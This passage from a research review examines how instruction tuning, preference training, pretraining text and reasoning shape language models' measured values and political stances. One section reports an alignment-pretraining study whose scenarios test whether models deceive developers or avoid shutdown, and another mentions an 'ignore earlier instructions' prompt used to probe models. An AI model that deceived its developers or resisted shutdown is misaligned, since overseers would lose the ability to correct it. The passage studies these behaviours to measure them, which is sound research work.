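A matched pair shows only the combined effect of all post-training. To separate the stages, researchers have to train models themselves, save copies along the way and vary one stage at a time. The experiments that do this mostly measure stances on public issues, such as immigration or the death penalty. They show how each kind of training can change the stances a model expresses, but not directly which stage raised a PVQ score for benevolence or lowered one for power.

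### Stances during instruction tuning

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment. The researchers started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen-3. They took their test questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. They removed purely factual questions and chose 50 on each of 11 topics, 550 in all.

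At each saved checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral. The model's stance on a topic is the average of GPT-4o's probabilities for these three labels, for example 0.30 support, 0.60 neutral and 0.10 oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

Two measures describe how a stance changes during a stage of training:

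- **Drift magnitude** is the probability of a stance at the end of the stage minus its probability at the start.
- **Drift time** is the share of the stage's training steps that the model needs to get close to the highest or lowest probability it will reach.

If the neutral probability rises from 0.40 to 0.70, the drift magnitude is +0.30. If the probability nears its peak after 200 of 2,000 steps, the drift time is 0.1.

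Bhatia and colleagues tuned each base model separately on WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and on Alpaca, which contains task requests and answers that text-davinci-003 generated. The datasets had very different effects. For example, Llama-3-3B's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 with WildChat but only 0.01 with Alpaca, which instead raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

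The WildChat change in stance had a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved WildChat checkpoints only every 500 steps in a run of roughly 6,000, so the stance had probably shifted by the first checkpoint and may have done so much earlier.

The content of the datasets explains most of the contrast. Among the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. The researchers examined 500 neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The WildChat models had therefore largely learned ChatGPT's habit of declining to take sides. On a values questionnaire, this habit might lead a model to deny having any values, which would lower its scores for kindness as well as power.

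Neither dataset was designed to teach values. Instruction tuning can evidently change a model's stances as a side effect of teaching it to follow requests, and the direction of the change depends on who or what wrote the training answers.

### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference training to the tuned models, using about 61,000 pairs of answers from each of two widely used public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared three methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the traditional algorithm for RLHF, penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. DPO also measures changes relative to the starting model. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops that comparison and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

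The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback:

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| DPO | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |

The paper describes these changes as minimal. That is fair for most of them, but SimPO's change of 0.27 on climate action is about 70% as large as the 0.38 change from instruction tuning on WildChat. In all nine cases, support rose, and neutrality fell by 0.05 to 0.24.

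One likely reason is that graders prefer answers that engage with the question over evasive ones. Preference training would then undo some of the evasiveness the model learned from WildChat. Support for climate action is closer to universalism than a refusal to comment is, so the model could sound more prosocial even if the graders had no preference for universalism.

The researchers attribute the small changes to a low "value gap", meaning the preferred and rejected answers usually take nearly the same stance. If 60% of both the preferred and the rejected answers support immigration, training can teach the model to be clearer or more thorough but does not reward it for supporting immigration more often.

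The gap may not be equally small for Schwartz's values. Graders of HH-RLHF judged answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer that helps a user hurt someone and one that refuses differ a great deal in concern for other people, though neither may take a position on immigration. The dataset could therefore teach a model something about benevolence while having almost no effect on its political stances.

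### Preference data with opposing values

Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide value gap between the preferred and rejected answers to test whether the data or the algorithms had limited the change. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset marked the supporting answers as preferred, and the other marked the opposing answers as preferred.

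The results for models first tuned on WildChat are below. Each figure is the change in the probability of the preferred stance, averaged over the 11 topics.

| Method | Llama-3-3B, support preferred | Llama-3-3B, opposition preferred | Qwen-3-4B, support preferred | Qwen-3-4B, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
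| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

DPO can change a model's stances when the data favour a particular stance. On abortion, DPO with one version of the data raised Llama-3-3B's probability of support by 0.84, and DPO with the other raised its probability of opposition by 0.90. The paper concludes that DPO strengthens stances the model already favours and only partly shifts the model towards others. This conclusion fits Qwen-3-4B better than Llama-3-3B, which on average moved slightly more towards opposition than towards support.

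Some of the topic scores may be unreliable. After DPO on answers that opposed racism, the two models' measured probabilities of supporting racism rose by 0.18 and 0.17. GPT-4o may sometimes have labeled support for fighting racism as support for racism.

The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. They attribute SimPO's to its fixed margin, since the model has little left to learn once the preferred answer is far enough ahead. When they varied these settings, a weaker penalty let PPO move the model further, but changing SimPO's margin made little difference. However, the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. Earlier work recommends these settings for each method, so the comparison shows what developers might see in practice, but it can't show that DPO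 is inherently better at changing values.

PPO also had much larger effects on models first tuned on Alpaca. When the preferred responses expressed opposition, PPO raised the probability of opposition by 0.36 on average, and DPO raised it by 0.27. The paper prints the same 198 drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B in this test, so the results for at least one of them must be wrong. Unless both sets of results are wrong, PPO sometimes changes the stances that instruction tuning produced.

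### Opinion mixtures and the order of training

In Bhatia and colleagues' wide-gap data, the preferred answer was always on the same side, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between two sides in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took questions from US opinion surveys on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They used half of the questions for training, with 25 rewordings of each, and the other half to test whether a preference carried over to new questions. They made eleven versions of the training data, with the share of answers from the first group ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

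The researchers trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, along five paths. Each path began with SFT. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO, DPO followed by GRPO, or GRPO followed by DPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that developers often use for reasoning training. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Here the reward depended on matching a group's opinion, so these runs are closer to preference training than to training on mathematics problems. In the main comparison, only the last stage used the unbalanced data, and earlier stages used an even mixture.

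The researchers scored each model as follows, where *p* is the share of the training answers that came from the first group:

agreement = answers matching the first group ÷ answers matching either group

amplification = agreement − *p* if *p* is above 0.5, or *p* − agreement if *p* is below 0.5

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 questions, the model gives the Democratic answer to 84, the Republican answer to 14 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement is 84/98, or 0.857, and its amplification is 0.857 − 0.70, or 0.157. Democratic answers are therefore more common in the model's output than in its training data.

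On the questions covered in training, average amplification across the three models and three pairs of groups ranged from 0.055 to 0.142. A model that always gave the more common group's answer would average 0.25, so most of the models were about halfway to that limit. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the group that was more common in training, but in eight of nine cases the lean was weaker than the imbalance in the data, so average amplification was negative.

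Liu and colleagues measured whether a model exaggerates an imbalance in its post-training data, whereas the question for the PVQ is whether post-training amplifies a tendency from pretraining. They could not measure any such tendency because the base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions.

The scoring should also produce some amplification, because it counts only a model's most likely answer. If a model learned to give the Democratic answer to every question with a probability of 70%, its agreement would be 1, because its most likely answer would always be Democratic. Liu and colleagues report that amplification persists when they score the full probabilities instead, but that the ranking of the training paths may change.

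With the original scoring, the paths that ended in GRPO amplified less than those that ended in SFT or DPO, and SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified least. The researchers suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that it learns little from GRPO. GRPO compared eight answers to each question. If all eight choose the same option, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

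The low amplification after GRPO may therefore reflect weak learning rather than greater fairness. These models had no strong preference for either group before the last stage. If that stage barely changed them, they would remain near an even balance, and the formula would give low amplification.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. They used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then tried to bring each one back to an even balance. A second round of SFT restored the balance in every version, using mixtures with 40% to 60% Democratic answers. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach balance. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore the balance with any mixture.

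DPO could thus create a strong preference in a neutral model but had trouble removing an existing one. For the prosocial profile, this suggests that DPO could easily strengthen the lean towards benevolence left by instruction tuning but would be less likely to reverse it. Learning rates also complicate this comparison, because the rate for SFT was 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. That difference alone could explain why SFT overwrote earlier preferences so easily.

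The order of training also affected how firmly a model held its preference. One test prompted models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages that ended up favouring Democrats, the prompt reversed 14% of the relevant answers if the model had favoured Democrats since the first stage, and 39% if the first stage had left it neutral. For models that had switched parties in the second stage, it reversed only 2% to 6%. How firmly a model holds its preference seems to depend more on whether it learned a clear preference in the first stage than on whether it kept that preference.

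Amplification was also lower when the models wrote out reasoning before answering. Their answers then closely matched the mixture in the training data, so a model trained on 70% Democratic answers gave roughly 70% Democratic answers. For SFT and DPO in this setting, GPT-5.4 wrote the example reasoning to justify answers the researchers had already chosen. The result therefore shows how models learn from data with arguments attached, and may not apply to models trained to reason on mathematics or programming.

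### Shifts on Schwartz's own values

In a study of how to steer a model towards chosen values, Zhang and colleagues report the separate effects of SFT and DPO on the ten Schwartz values. They scored each value from 0 to 1 using the World Values Survey method described earlier. The table shows the size of the change for the three values in the prosocial profile and the average size over all ten.

| Value | Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO |
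|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.763 | 0.528 | 0.620 | 0.253 |
| Universalism | 0.390 | 0.268 | 0.264 | 0.071 |
| Power | 0.835 | 0.495 | 0.835 | 0.335 |
| Average of ten | 0.628 | 0.426 | 0.486 | 0.272 |

SFT produced the larger change in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and value, with achievement in Qwen2.5-7B the only exception. These numbers are not direct evidence that instruction tuning shapes values more than preference training does, because they measure something else.

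Both models were already instruction-tuned, so the changes come on top of whatever their developers' post-training had done. The figures also give only the size of each change, so the 0.835 for power could be a rise or a fall. Because the experiment was designed to steer values, the table shows how far a value can be pushed, which may not resemble what ordinary training does to it. For Qwen2.5-7B, changing the prompt moved the ten values by an average of 0.42, more than DPO did.

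SFT and DPO may have used different data. All 20 DPO figures reappear unchanged in a table meant to test the results on a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, although the prompting figures differ there. It is therefore unclear which dataset produced the DPO figures. The power scores also seem to be based on very few questions, because every change in them is close to a multiple of one sixth. One different answer could therefore change a score substantially.

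### How much of the profile preference training explains

Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues show that supervised training on example answers can set a model's stances without preference training. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence of the same pattern in safety behaviour. A model could therefore acquire the prosocial profile before preference training begins.

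Preference training may still have contributed indirectly, because instruction-tuning data often come from chatbots that have already had preference training. The WildChat answers, for example, came from ChatGPT, so a base model fine-tuned on them also learns some of the results of OpenAI's preference training. An experiment can therefore correctly attribute a change in the new model to instruction tuning even if the stance first came from ChatGPT's preference training.

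Removing opinions from the data may not solve this problem. Liu and colleagues had partisan versions of Llama-3.1-8B answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, covering school mathematics, general knowledge and the meaning of ambiguous sentences. They then trained smaller base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on those answers. In every combination they tested, the smaller models leaned towards the views of the model that wrote their training answers, even though the training data contained no opinion questions. A prosocial chatbot's answers about arithmetic could perhaps pass on its values in the same way, although Liu and colleagues tested only opinions they had deliberately trained into the models.

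The weak effect of ordinary preference data also may not extend to commercial models. In the public datasets UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two answers usually express similar values. A developer who wants a caring and fair assistant can collect comparisons in which one answer is clearly more caring, and the wide-gap experiments show that DPO on comparisons with such clear differences can move a stance by half the scale or more. The findings on public data therefore don't rule out a large contribution from preference training in a released checkpoint whose preference data are secret.

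On this evidence, a model can acquire new stances without preference training, which probably tends to strengthen what instruction tuning has taught unless the preference data clearly favor different stances. It is still a guess that the same holds for PVQ scores. A direct test would give the questionnaire to a base model, to the same model after instruction tuning, and again after preference training, and would report power as well as benevolence and universalism. People would have to write the instruction data, because data from a chatbot would bring the effects of that chatbot's preference training into the second measurement.

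## What pretraining contributes to later value scores

Instruction tuning and preference training adjust a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens. If pretraining leaves value tendencies that survive those adjustments, two models with different pretraining should still differ after identical post-training. Researchers have tested this by comparing models with different base models and by changing the pretraining text. None of these experiments used the PVQ.

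### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading open reward models, the models that score answers in RLHF. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Six of the ten were built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2.

The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score one-word answers. They then compared the ranks of words from two lists that psychologists had compiled. One list has agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern a person's own goals, and the other has communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. Half of the 54 questions asked for the worst thing instead of the best, to guard against a model that scores certain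 words highly whatever the question.

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing.

The Llama-based models favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring words included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models, so both families favored communion over agency. The prosocial profile is mostly a tendency the families share, and because the method is designed to find differences between them, it provides little evidence of where a shared tendency came from.

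### Tracing the difference to the base models

To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 nouns from the lists. They calculated these probabilities from the models' logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities). The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions both differed in the same way as the reward models, so the difference existed before Meta or Google did any post-training. This test also suits base models better than a questionnaire does, because it needs no rating scale.

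A second test treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. If Gemma gives a word probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, the word's score is:

score = ½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)

The first factor keeps very rare words from dominating. A word with probabilities of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.4 in Llama scores 0.35, while one with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0004 scores only 0.00035, even though the ratio is the same. Among about 85,000 tokens that the two instruction-tuned models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

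### The same preference data on different models

The ten reward models came from several developers, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data and settings for both. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 preference pairs. They also took samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

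With Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together, while the public datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used for preference training had about 61,000 pairs each.

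A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the other two had not closed even at the largest sample size, 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

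These training runs began with instruction-tuned models, so the remaining differences could partly come from Meta's and Google's post-training. The probabilities in the pretrained versions make pretraining the more likely source, but the researchers checked those probabilities in only one model from each family.

A biased reward model could also amplify a tendency from pretraining. In the standard theory of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. Suppose a base model is 1.5 times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and a reward model built on it inherits a bias toward "love" that doubles those odds. The trained model will then be three times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", even if the people who compared the answers had no preference between the two words.

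### Agency, communion and Schwartz's values

Agency and communion are broader than any of Schwartz's values. A scale by Trapnell and Paulhus, reprinted in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset, measures the same two dimensions in people. Schwartz's own survey items appear in *Decision Support System for Technology Opportunity Discovery* (2026). Matching the two by their wording, and adding "freedom" from Christian and colleagues' examples, gives roughly this:

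| Dimension | Words | Closest Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Wealth, power, status | Power |
| Agency | Influence, ambition, achievement | Achievement |
| Agency | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Agency | Excitement | Stimulation |
| Agency | Freedom | Self-direction |
| Communion | Altruism, compassion, loyalty | Benevolence |
| Communion | Politeness, civility | Conformity |
| Communion | Humility | Tradition |

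A preference for communion could therefore reflect high conformity as well as high benevolence, and a preference for agency may not involve power. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* defines self-direction mainly as independent thought and action, which fits "Freedom". The contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" is then mostly between self-direction and benevolence, which people in most countries rank near the top of their values.

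Universalism is the hardest value to infer from communion, which concerns relationships more than strangers or nature. Christian and colleagues also used a word list for five moral concerns. On questions about the best thing, Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher than Llama-based models did, while Llama-based models ranked words about fairness and authority higher. Care is close to benevolence and fairness is close to universalism, so a model family may score higher on one of these prosocial values but not the other. This evidence isn't enough to predict which family would score higher on the PVQ's universalism items.

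### Changing what the pretraining text says about AI

Llama and Gemma differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which pretraining text matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the text said about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text without most documents about AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. All four models then had the same instruction tuning and DPO.

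The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held out the rest. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action when the prompt told them they were an AI:

| Pretraining text | Covered, base | Covered, post-trained | Held out, base | Held out, post-trained |
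|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 12% | 6% | 10% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI lowered the base model's rate by 36 points on the covered scenarios. After post-training, the difference was still 29 points, or 22 points when the researchers left the sentence about being an AI out of the prompt. About 60% to 80% of the effect therefore remained.

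The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was an exception. It was the worst base model on the covered scenarios, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added these documents only late in pretraining, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action about 47% of the time, more than the model trained on ordinary text. Pretraining can therefore have a large effect on later scores, but the direction of that effect may not be predictable from the base model's score.

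Broad personality traits changed much less. The base models had similar Big Five scores, and post-training removed most of their differences in Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. This matters for the PVQ because it measures general priorities, not what an AI would do if someone tried to shut it down.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a similar limit. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on some of Tice and colleagues' documents between pretraining and post-training. The documents about well-behaved AI still gave the best results on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though the differences were smaller. They had no consistent advantage over documents about badly behaved AI in other chat tests or in tests of AI agents. On a test of concern for human well-being,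 the closest of these to Schwartz's prosocial values, the documents about badly behaved AI gave better results. OpenAI added the documents only after ordinary pretraining, so the results don't rule out a stronger effect from earlier exposure.

### Adding values from the start of pretraining

Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training. For early work on separating its effects from those of pretraining, they cite *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). Minder and colleagues pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. In some versions, they inserted a short first-person comment into about 10% of the documents. Another language model wrote the comments, judging each document by a written set of principles. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models, only in the final stage for others, and not at all for the rest. All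 the models then received the same instruction tuning and no preference training.

The researchers measured values with dilemmas in which each option favoured different values. They shuffled the options to limit position bias, used the probabilities each model assigned to the options to determine its choices, and ranked 16 values. Models trained on the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. All the others ranked learning and creativity highest, including the model trained on the comments only in the final stage. In dilemmas with a risky option, the model trained on the comments only from the start chose that option about 18 points less often than the model with ordinary pretraining.

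Another experiment shows more directly that a value can pass from pretraining into an assistant's answers. Minder and colleagues removed every instruction-tuning example that cited a particular principle. A model trained on the comments from the start still cited that principle 21% as often as it did after full instruction tuning, while a model with ordinary pretraining never cited it.

However, this transfer depended on the later training data. In the main experiment, the instruction-tuning answers expressed the same principles as the comments. When the researchers kept the requests but used the datasets' original answers, the advantage on risky choices disappeared. The new order of values also appeared only at the larger scale, not in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

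Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, also found that later data affect how well a value survives. They started with models that had acquired compassion for animals, a concern closest to universalism, before post-training. The models kept more of this compassion after post-training on coding than on general helpfulness, by 32 percentage points on English test items and 26 on items in other languages. All the post-training data were in English. If the same holds for the PVQ, a matched pair could show a large drop in universalism because of the tasks the developer trained the model to do, even if none of the examples concerned values.

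Most of these experiments show what developers can add to pretraining, which may differ from what models learn from ordinary text. Two of them also tested existing web text by removing part of it. Minder and colleagues trained one version that learned nothing from harmful documents, and it still put learning and creativity first, like the model with ordinary pretraining. When Tice and colleagues removed documents about AI, models made fewer misaligned choices, so existing writing about AI seems to make models behave worse when they answer as an AI. If that extends to the PVQ, a base model's prosocial tendency would have to come from other text.

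### Assistant-style text in pretraining data

One possible source is text written by earlier chatbots. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) state in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that Alibaba mixed "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into Qwen2's pretraining, as it had for earlier Qwen models. Existing Qwen models also wrote some of the pretraining text.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes pretraining Qwen2.5 partly on synthetic text generated by Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a chat model that had already had preference training. The text was mainly about mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a reward model helped filter it. The section on pretraining data contains no mention of instruction data or chat transcripts. Alibaba probably still included instruction data, judging by its earlier practice.

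The base version of Qwen2.5-7B had no post-training, but its pretraining data included text written by a model that did. That text was technical, but it could still have affected the base model's values, since Liu and colleagues' small models picked up partisan opinions from another model's answers to mathematics questions. Christian and colleagues' Qwen-based reward model may also reflect an assistant's outlook, since its highest-scoring words early in training included "Instruction", "Giving" and "Information". But that reward model started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, so its high scores for these words may not come from pretraining.

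*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* found that tuning hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's benevolence and universalism scores, possibly because its base model already answered somewhat like an assistant. But this base model separated the ten values no more clearly than the base versions of Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B did. Both scores also rose by about a point after tuning in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba developed too. If assistant-like text in pretraining explained the small change in Qwen2.5-7B, we would expect a small change in the Qwen3 model as well, unless Alibaba had stopped using such text. Tuning may instead have lowered Qwen2.5-7B's other ratings, as suggested earlier, which would explain the result equally well.

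Chatbot-written text in the pretraining data also makes it harder to tell whether post-training created a preference or amplified an existing one. If a base model favours benevolence over power, it may have learned this from people's writing or from an earlier chatbot's. In the second case, comparing a matched pair of base and tuned models would suggest amplification, even though the earlier chatbot's post-training created the preference. Base models whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT avoid this problem, but they are weaker. A better test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with chatbot-written text and one without, and give both the PVQ before any tuning.

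## Reasoning training and reasoning before answering

Leading chat models now usually write out some reasoning before they answer. A change in their value scores could come from changes to the weights during training or from the reasoning text itself, and studies of models' values rarely separate the two effects.

### What "with reasoning" can mean

Papers on values draw conclusions about reasoning from three different comparisons:

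| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| A reasoning model and an ordinary chat model | The weights and, usually, the reasoning text |
| One reasoning model with its thinking mode on and off | The reasoning text |
| An ordinary chat model with and without a prompt to reason step by step | The reasoning text, in a model with no special training for it |

Suppose a chat model has a centred benevolence score of +0.6. After reasoning training, it scores +0.7 with thinking mode off and +0.9 with it on. Comparing the original model with the new one in thinking mode shows a rise of 0.3, while switching thinking mode on in the new model shows a rise of 0.2. The remaining 0.1 comes from the new weights, and researchers can measure it only by running both checkpoints without reasoning text. If the original model reaches +0.8 when prompted to think step by step, then reasoning text can raise the score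 even without reasoning training.

The word "base" is also confusing because *Value Portrait* uses it for ordinary chat models, while Zhang and colleagues use it in their plots for any model that answers directly.

Distilled reasoning models learn by imitating a larger model's reasoning. DeepSeek trained its R1-Distill models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, using supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, so their scores can't show how reinforcement learning changes values. The scores may instead reflect the larger model's values, just as the small models in Liu and colleagues' experiment reflected a larger model's partisan opinions.

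### Reasoning models on realistic replies

The most cited evidence that reasoning makes models more prosocial comes from *Value Portrait*. Song and colleagues later used its queries and replies to measure probabilities, but in the original test, each of the 44 models read a real query and a possible reply, then rated how similar the reply was to its own thoughts, using the PVQ's six options. People's scores on the 21-item PVQ determine which values a reply counts towards. The researchers averaged the ratings across three prompt wordings, each with the options in both orders, then centred them.

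The prompt tells the model to answer with one of the six phrases and nothing else. An ordinary chat model therefore gives its rating immediately, while a reasoning model can still think first.

OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini scored +0.72 and +0.82 on benevolence, above the +0.49 average of the six ordinary GPT models. The ordinary models ranged from +0.10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to +0.79 for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored higher than o1-mini. Only o3-mini was also more prosocial than the ordinary average on universalism and power, the other two values in the prosocial profile. It scored +0.72 on universalism and −0.40 on power, where a lower score is more prosocial, while o1-mini scored +0.23 and 0.00. The ordinary models averaged +0.24 and −0.18.

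The other families allow closer comparisons. In each cell, the ordinary version's score comes first:

| Comparison | Benevolence | Universalism | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with thinking | 0.65 → 0.95 | 0.32 → 0.47 | −0.35 → −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.40 → 0.43 | −0.34 → −0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.51 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.50 | −0.20 → −0.20 |
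| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.10 → 0.14 | 0.01 → −0.50 | 0.03 → 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.47 → 0.34 | 0.25 → −0.03 | −0.11 → −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.35 → 0.30 | −0.37 → −0.18 |

The researchers conclude from the Claude, Gemini and GPT results that reasoning consistently raises benevolence and universalism. DeepSeek-R1 fits this pattern, but in the distilled models universalism fell at all three sizes, and benevolence also fell in the 7B model. Power hardly changed in the three large pairs and rose slightly in the distilled ones, so even the favourable results show only half of the prosocial profile, with higher benevolence and universalism but without a clear drop in power.

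The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an optional thinking mode, so both of its scores probably come from the same weights. If so, the reasoning text would account for the whole 0.30 rise in benevolence. Flash Thinking was a separate experimental release, so its weights may differ from those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in ways unrelated to reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share their pretraining, but their post-training differed throughout, so differences between their scores can't be attributed to reasoning training alone.

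The distilled models differ from the Qwen chat models in more than reasoning. DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B versions on Qwen models specialised for mathematics, so only the 14B pair shares the same pretraining. The distilled models also had no preference training, unlike the Qwen chat models. Their lower universalism scores could therefore come from the lack of ordinary assistant training rather than from learning to reason.

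### Does reasoning reinforce ethical leanings?

*Value Portrait* speculates that step-by-step reasoning may gradually strengthen a model's ethical leanings. A model that slightly favours a caring reply at first might list reasons for it, and then rate the reply higher because of them.

The three large pairs partly support this idea. The ordinary and reasoning versions ranked the ten values in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of about .95 for Claude, .98 for Gemini and .92 for DeepSeek. The scores were also further apart in the reasoning versions, which makes this amplification in the terms used for matched pairs. Their standard deviation across the ten values rose by 29% in Claude, 9% in Gemini and 34% in DeepSeek.

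But values other than ethical ones also rose. Self-direction, which does not concern other people's welfare, went from 0.40 to 0.71 in Claude, from 0.53 to 0.64 in Gemini and from 0.34 to 0.70 in DeepSeek. In Claude and DeepSeek it rose by more than benevolence did. Reasoning also did not strengthen every value the models already favoured, since security fell by 0.19 in Gemini and 0.18 in DeepSeek. The claim that scores rise "progressively" is untested, because two points, one with reasoning and one without, can't show whether a score keeps rising as the reasoning gets longer.

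Reasoning may raise a model's benevolence score by helping it tell good advice from bad, even if it cares no more about people than before. In one query, a step-parent has forced a seven-year-old to finish a level in a video game. One possible reply praises perseverance, warns that force could backfire and suggests letting the child face the natural consequences of quitting. It counts towards both benevolence and universalism. In another query, a woman is at home with two small children while her husband spends the year on sports. One reply tells her to embrace "social independence" and build a circle of friends, which could ease her resentment without her confronting him. It counts towards hedonism, and people high in benevolence tended to reject it. A model that thinks for longer about which advice would work could prefer the first reply to the second.

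Many of the individual links between replies and values are also probably spurious. One reply, about a vegetarian who does most of the cooking and a wife who wants meat, counts towards both benevolence and power, which are meant to conflict. About 46 people rated each reply, and in a sample of that size a correlation of at least .30 in either direction occurs by chance roughly 4% of the time. The researchers tested 520 replies against ten values, so chance alone would produce about 220 links, and they found 549. The links do carry information as a group. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song et al.) tested them on people whose ratings had not helped to create them, and those people still gave higher ratings to replies that matched their questionnaire profiles. But because so many individual links are doubtful, a change of 0.03, like Gemini's on universalism,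 means little.

### Step-by-step prompts and survey questions

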